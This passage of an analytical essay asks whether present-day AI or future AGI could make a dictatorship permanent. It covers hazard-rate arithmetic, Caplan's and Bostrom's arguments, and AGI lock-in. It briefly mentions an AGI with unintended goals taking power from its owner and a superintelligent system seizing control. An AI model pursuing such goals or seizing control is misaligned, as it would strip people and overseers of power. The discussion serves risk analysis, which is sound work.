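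6. All of this will remain true for as long as humanity might otherwise have recovered.

If such a regime also ruled the world, it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

Present-day AI helps a ruler most against the public, and facial recognition seems to have modestly weakened unrest in China. But making revolt rarer doesn't prevent it forever, and the regime still needs people to carry out arrests. AI can also help a ruler watch his inner circle, although this makes him more dependent on whoever runs the monitoring.

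Current models seem unlikely to guarantee loyal successors. A ruling party could have a model search everything each leadership candidate has written or said on the phone for signs of liberal doubts. That might catch someone careless. But Khrushchev spent years as one of Stalin's trusted subordinates and later denounced him, and an ambitious official who knows that a machine reads his messages will write what a loyal official would write. Caplan believes the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners, and that it failed to do so because keeping power was not its members' top priority. A model could have ranked the candidates for them, but they would still have been free to choose Gorbachev.

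Surveillance of a regime's own citizens does not protect it from invasion, but open-weight models might ease Caplan's dilemma a little. A closed country can run one offline, so its engineers could consult much of the world's published science without contact with foreigners. But they could also use it to learn how people live abroad, unless the censors had retrained it, and it would contain nothing discovered after its training ended.

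AI might also prevent some fatal mistakes. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A ruler could ask a model for a blunt assessment because, unlike a frightened official, it has no career to protect. But officials would still write many of the reports it used, and Stalin's main problem was that he refused to believe the evidence he had.

### How rarely would it have to fail?

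The remaining premise, about duration, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *h* be a regime's annual hazard of falling. If *h* never changes, the chance of lasting *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*,

and half of all such regimes will have fallen after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*) years.

| Annual hazard | Half have fallen after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | practically nil |
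| 2.5% | 27 years | 8% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 93% | about 50% |

Cutting a regime's annual hazard of collapse from 5% to 2.5% would double the time it typically lasts, and many people would spend their whole working lives under a dictator who would otherwise have fallen. Yet the regime would still have almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of that, the hazard would have to fall about 72-fold from 5%, to roughly one collapse in every 1,400 years of rule. Bostrom has in mind a much longer period, the billion or so years for which the Earth may remain habitable. An even chance of lasting a million years would require an annual hazard of about one in 1.4 million.

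A ruler who wanted odds like these would have to reduce every serious danger. As an invented example, suppose that a 5% annual hazard is made up of 2 percentage points from insiders, 1.5 from uprisings, 0.75 from reform by the regime's own leaders, 0.5 from elections and 0.25 from foreign armies. If AI eliminated uprisings and halved the danger from insiders, the total would drop to 2.5%. If it eliminated everything except foreign armies, half of such regimes would still fall within 277 years.

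The hazard may not be constant, though. It may appear to fall over time because weak regimes collapse first. Suppose half of all new regimes have a 9% hazard and the other half have a 1% hazard, so the average is 5%. After 50 years, nearly all the weak regimes have collapsed and the average among the survivors is about 1.1%, although no individual regime has become safer. A new regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about one in 46,000, far higher than the first row of the table implies.

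A regime's risk of collapse can also rise over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he later falls from power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Subordinates who are better informed than he is then cannot stop him from making a disastrous decision, such as Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. If this is right, AI that makes repression cheaper could protect a regime in the short term while making it more likely to destroy itself a decade later.

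The largest uncertainty is whether past hazards are any guide to future ones. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI leaves a regime with an annual hazard of 2.5%, and a 1% chance that it lowers the hazard to 0.01%. The chance of the regime lasting 1,000 years is then about 0.9%, and almost all of it comes from the 1% case. Bostrom similarly argues that when a scientific analysis gives a catastrophe a very small probability, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. The danger of a permanent regime therefore depends less on how much AI improves ordinary repression than on whether anything could push the hazard close to zero.

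### AI that keeps the founder's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can perform every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

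AGI is central to their argument because people die, change their minds and want things for themselves. A human founder can leave written instructions, but later readers have to interpret them. An AGI could itself serve as the instructions, since it could judge situations the founder never imagined. Its owners could store identical copies in many places and use error correction to keep them intact.

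Learning might still change an AGI's values over time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could guard against this by starting a fresh copy with the original values for each important decision, telling it only what it needed to know and asking it what to do. The institution could also brief several copies differently and have them debate or decide by majority vote. AGI systems could also replace its staff, so that it no longer depended on soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. If the institution already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

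Some of this is possible without AGI. A party could train a present-day model on its founder's writings, store copies at many secure sites, and consult an identical copy a century later about a disputed point of doctrine. But users can often steer today's models with careful wording, and the model would have no way to enforce its answer. The officials who controlled the files could retrain the model or ignore it, just as Deng departed from Mao's teachings while Mao's books were still available.

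The argument about staff is even weaker for existing models, which can replace some analysts and clerks but not the people a regime needs to guard its buildings and fight its wars. Finnveden and colleagues also assume world dominance, in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, and no advance in software would bring that about. They do say it is plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability. AGI may therefore not be a strict requirement, but they do not describe a version that would work with current models.

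A dictator who handed his state to an AGI with the wrong goals might lose power to it. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable AI pursues the goals its owner intends, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their argument than of the parts about storing information and suppressing rivals.

Some rulers have also tried to avoid the succession problem by extending their own lives. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life-extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.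 This fits the evidence that rivals and crowds remove many rulers before they die of old age. A longer life might matter more to a ruler who had already dealt with those threats.

An 80,000 Hours guide roughly estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over the next century at about 0.3%. This is the product of three figures that the guide admits are guesses: a 25% chance that future technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The first figure implies that the necessary tools may never exist, so the estimate does not support the idea that current models are already sufficient.

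### Does it have to rule the world?

A regime that ruled one country forever would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if the rest of humanity could still flourish. In his 2002 scheme it would be a "local" and "terminal" disaster, like the genocide or permanent enslavement of one people. 80,000 Hours counts it as a form of stable totalitarianism, because a substantial fraction of humanity could be trapped even if much of the future's value survived. The organization adds that a regime in control of a great power could influence global matters such as space governance.

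This is partly a dispute about terms, but a regime's reach could also affect how long it lasts. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, the 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance that the world ends up with a single government. Caplan calls the figures guesswork, but the 250-fold gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much the argument depends on whether rival countries remain.

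Foreign rivals can end such a regime, but not reliably. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, but the Kim family has governed North Korea since 1948 next to South Korea, now one of the richest democracies in Asia. Nuclear weapons make invasion much riskier, and a powerful neighbour may prefer a hostile dictatorship to chaos on its border. Economic decline is also unreliable, if Caplan is right that Communist rule was most secure when the economy was at its worst. Decline brings down a regime mainly by weakening its army relative to others or by making its own leaders lose faith in it.

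A world state would have no neighbours, but it could still face rivals from within. Somebody would have to govern Africa and somebody else command the forces in Asia, and either could break away with the territory and troops they controlled. The rest of the elite would then have another country to compare theirs with, as Soviet officials did. Caplan's argument therefore holds only if a world state can also stop its own provinces from becoming rivals, and the regional commanders would be the insiders whom present-day AI is least able to control.

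Current AI does little to bring a world government closer. One may be more likely to grow out of efforts to prevent other disasters. Bostrom warns that global monitoring strong enough to stop anyone from misusing a very dangerous technology could itself lead to a repressive world regime. 80,000 Hours similarly worries that a tyrant might capture international institutions after democratic governments had given them strong powers. Neither concludes that countries should avoid cooperating, since the dangers that cooperation is meant to prevent could also be permanent.

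### Surviving until better tools arrive

Present-day AI might keep a regime in power until more capable AI could make its rule permanent. Suppose AGI arrives in 20 years. A regime with a 5% annual risk of losing power has a 36% chance of lasting until then, and halving that risk to 2.5% raises the chance to 60%. Even a moderate gain in durability could therefore affect who governs a country when lock-in becomes possible.

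Finnveden and colleagues describe how such a regime might continue from there. It would not need all the technology or resources at the start, because it could first make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to become secure for a few centuries, and so on. If its chance of falling began at 5% a year and halved every 20 years, it would have about a 23% chance of never falling, whereas a regime with any constant annual risk must eventually fall. But if AI capability stayed at its present level, it is hard to see what would keep halving the risk once the police had installed the software and learned to use it.

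The strongest reason to think that entrenchment today could have permanent effects is that a regime might survive until AGI arrives and then use it to stay in power, but this relies on AI that does not yet exist. The same argument applies to anything else that prolongs a regime, such as an oil boom that keeps a dictator in office for another 20 years. The regime would also still have to get hold of AGI. 80,000 Hours points out that it wouldn't have to be the first to develop the technology, because it could buy, copy or steal it. But if its rivals had AGI too, it would need to keep them from using theirs against it.

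The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that smaller harms from AI, including surveillance, manipulation, loss of trust and economic disruption, could accumulate and worsen one another. Society might eventually become so weak that it collapses irreversibly after a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh thinks people pay too much attention to decisive events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

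For autocracies, this would mean that no single regime has to become permanent. Each democracy that falls leaves exiles with one less refuge and officials elsewhere with one less example of a better life, so other dictatorships may each last a little longer. If enough countries fell, the free societies that Caplan relies on might disappear without anyone conquering the world.

Accumulating harms could become irreversible only if they built up faster than people repaired them. Hungarian voters removed Orbán after 16 years, and Bangladesh's internet became freer after Hasina fled, so some of the damage is reversible. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends very differently from Caplan's, because a society on the verge of collapse would struggle to run a surveillance system that has to work without interruption for 1,000 years. Accumulating harms are a good reason to act without waiting for a dramatic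 event, but they don't explain how a weakened world would come under permanent authoritarian rule.

### How much weight can the far future bear?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, considers how values, as well as governments, could become entrenched. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses the term "value lock-in" for an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. He compares society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may cool and set. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he regards AGI as a likely cause of lock-in, because copies of software need not age or die.

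Values can outlive the government that imposed them, so they could be locked in even if the regime itself is unlikely to survive. Confucian ideas outlasted one Chinese dynasty after another, but they also changed a great deal. The economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea of lock-in more generally because values have drifted throughout history, and he doubts that artificial minds would end this drift. Present-day AI does little to support MacAskill's argument about value lock-in, because censors who train chatbots to repeat official values can also retrain them whenever those values change.

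Other critics object to measuring a catastrophe by what humanity could have achieved. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that this approach builds contested moral views into the definition of existential risk, including the view that humanity should aim for a future with vast numbers of people and advanced technology. Someone who rejects those views may still think a permanent world dictatorship would be terrible because of what it would do to the people living under it.

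The choice of measure matters a great deal. Bostrom calculates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 more human lives, so reducing existential risk by one part in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives in expectation. On that measure, a tiny reduction in the risk of permanent tyranny would be worth more than preventing Mao's Great Leap Forward, which starved about 30 million people to death. Bostrom's estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, such as that a life has the same value whenever it occurs. But even someone who accepts them would need to know that a policy reduced the risk by that much, and nobody can measure such a small effect on events centuries away.

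The long-run estimates are also based on little research. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on a forum for people interested in such risks, called the existing discussion "pretty lame".

### Tyrannies that end

The Khmer Rouge held power in Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of the population. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. All of these regimes fell or became less violent, so they were endurable in Bostrom's sense, but he noted that a disaster that is endurable for humanity can be terminal for individuals and persecuted ethnic groups.

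The longest-lasting regimes are not necessarily the deadliest. Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, because its main purpose was to change how people lived. A government that used AI to find its few hundred most effective opponents might last longer than Mao's and kill far fewer people. Most of the harm would then come from the extra years everyone spent without rights. If a regime has the same chance of falling every year, cutting that chance from 5% to 2.5% extends its average life from 20 years to 40. In a country of 50 million people, that adds a billion years of life under dictatorship.

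A temporary tyranny could also make a permanent disaster more likely. Caplan points out that governments are worse at foreseeing dangers when reporting a problem looks like disloyalty, although they can mobilise quickly against dangers they take seriously. A doctor who is afraid to report an unusual infection, or an officer who is afraid to admit that a missile warning may be false, could cause damage that long outlasts the government.
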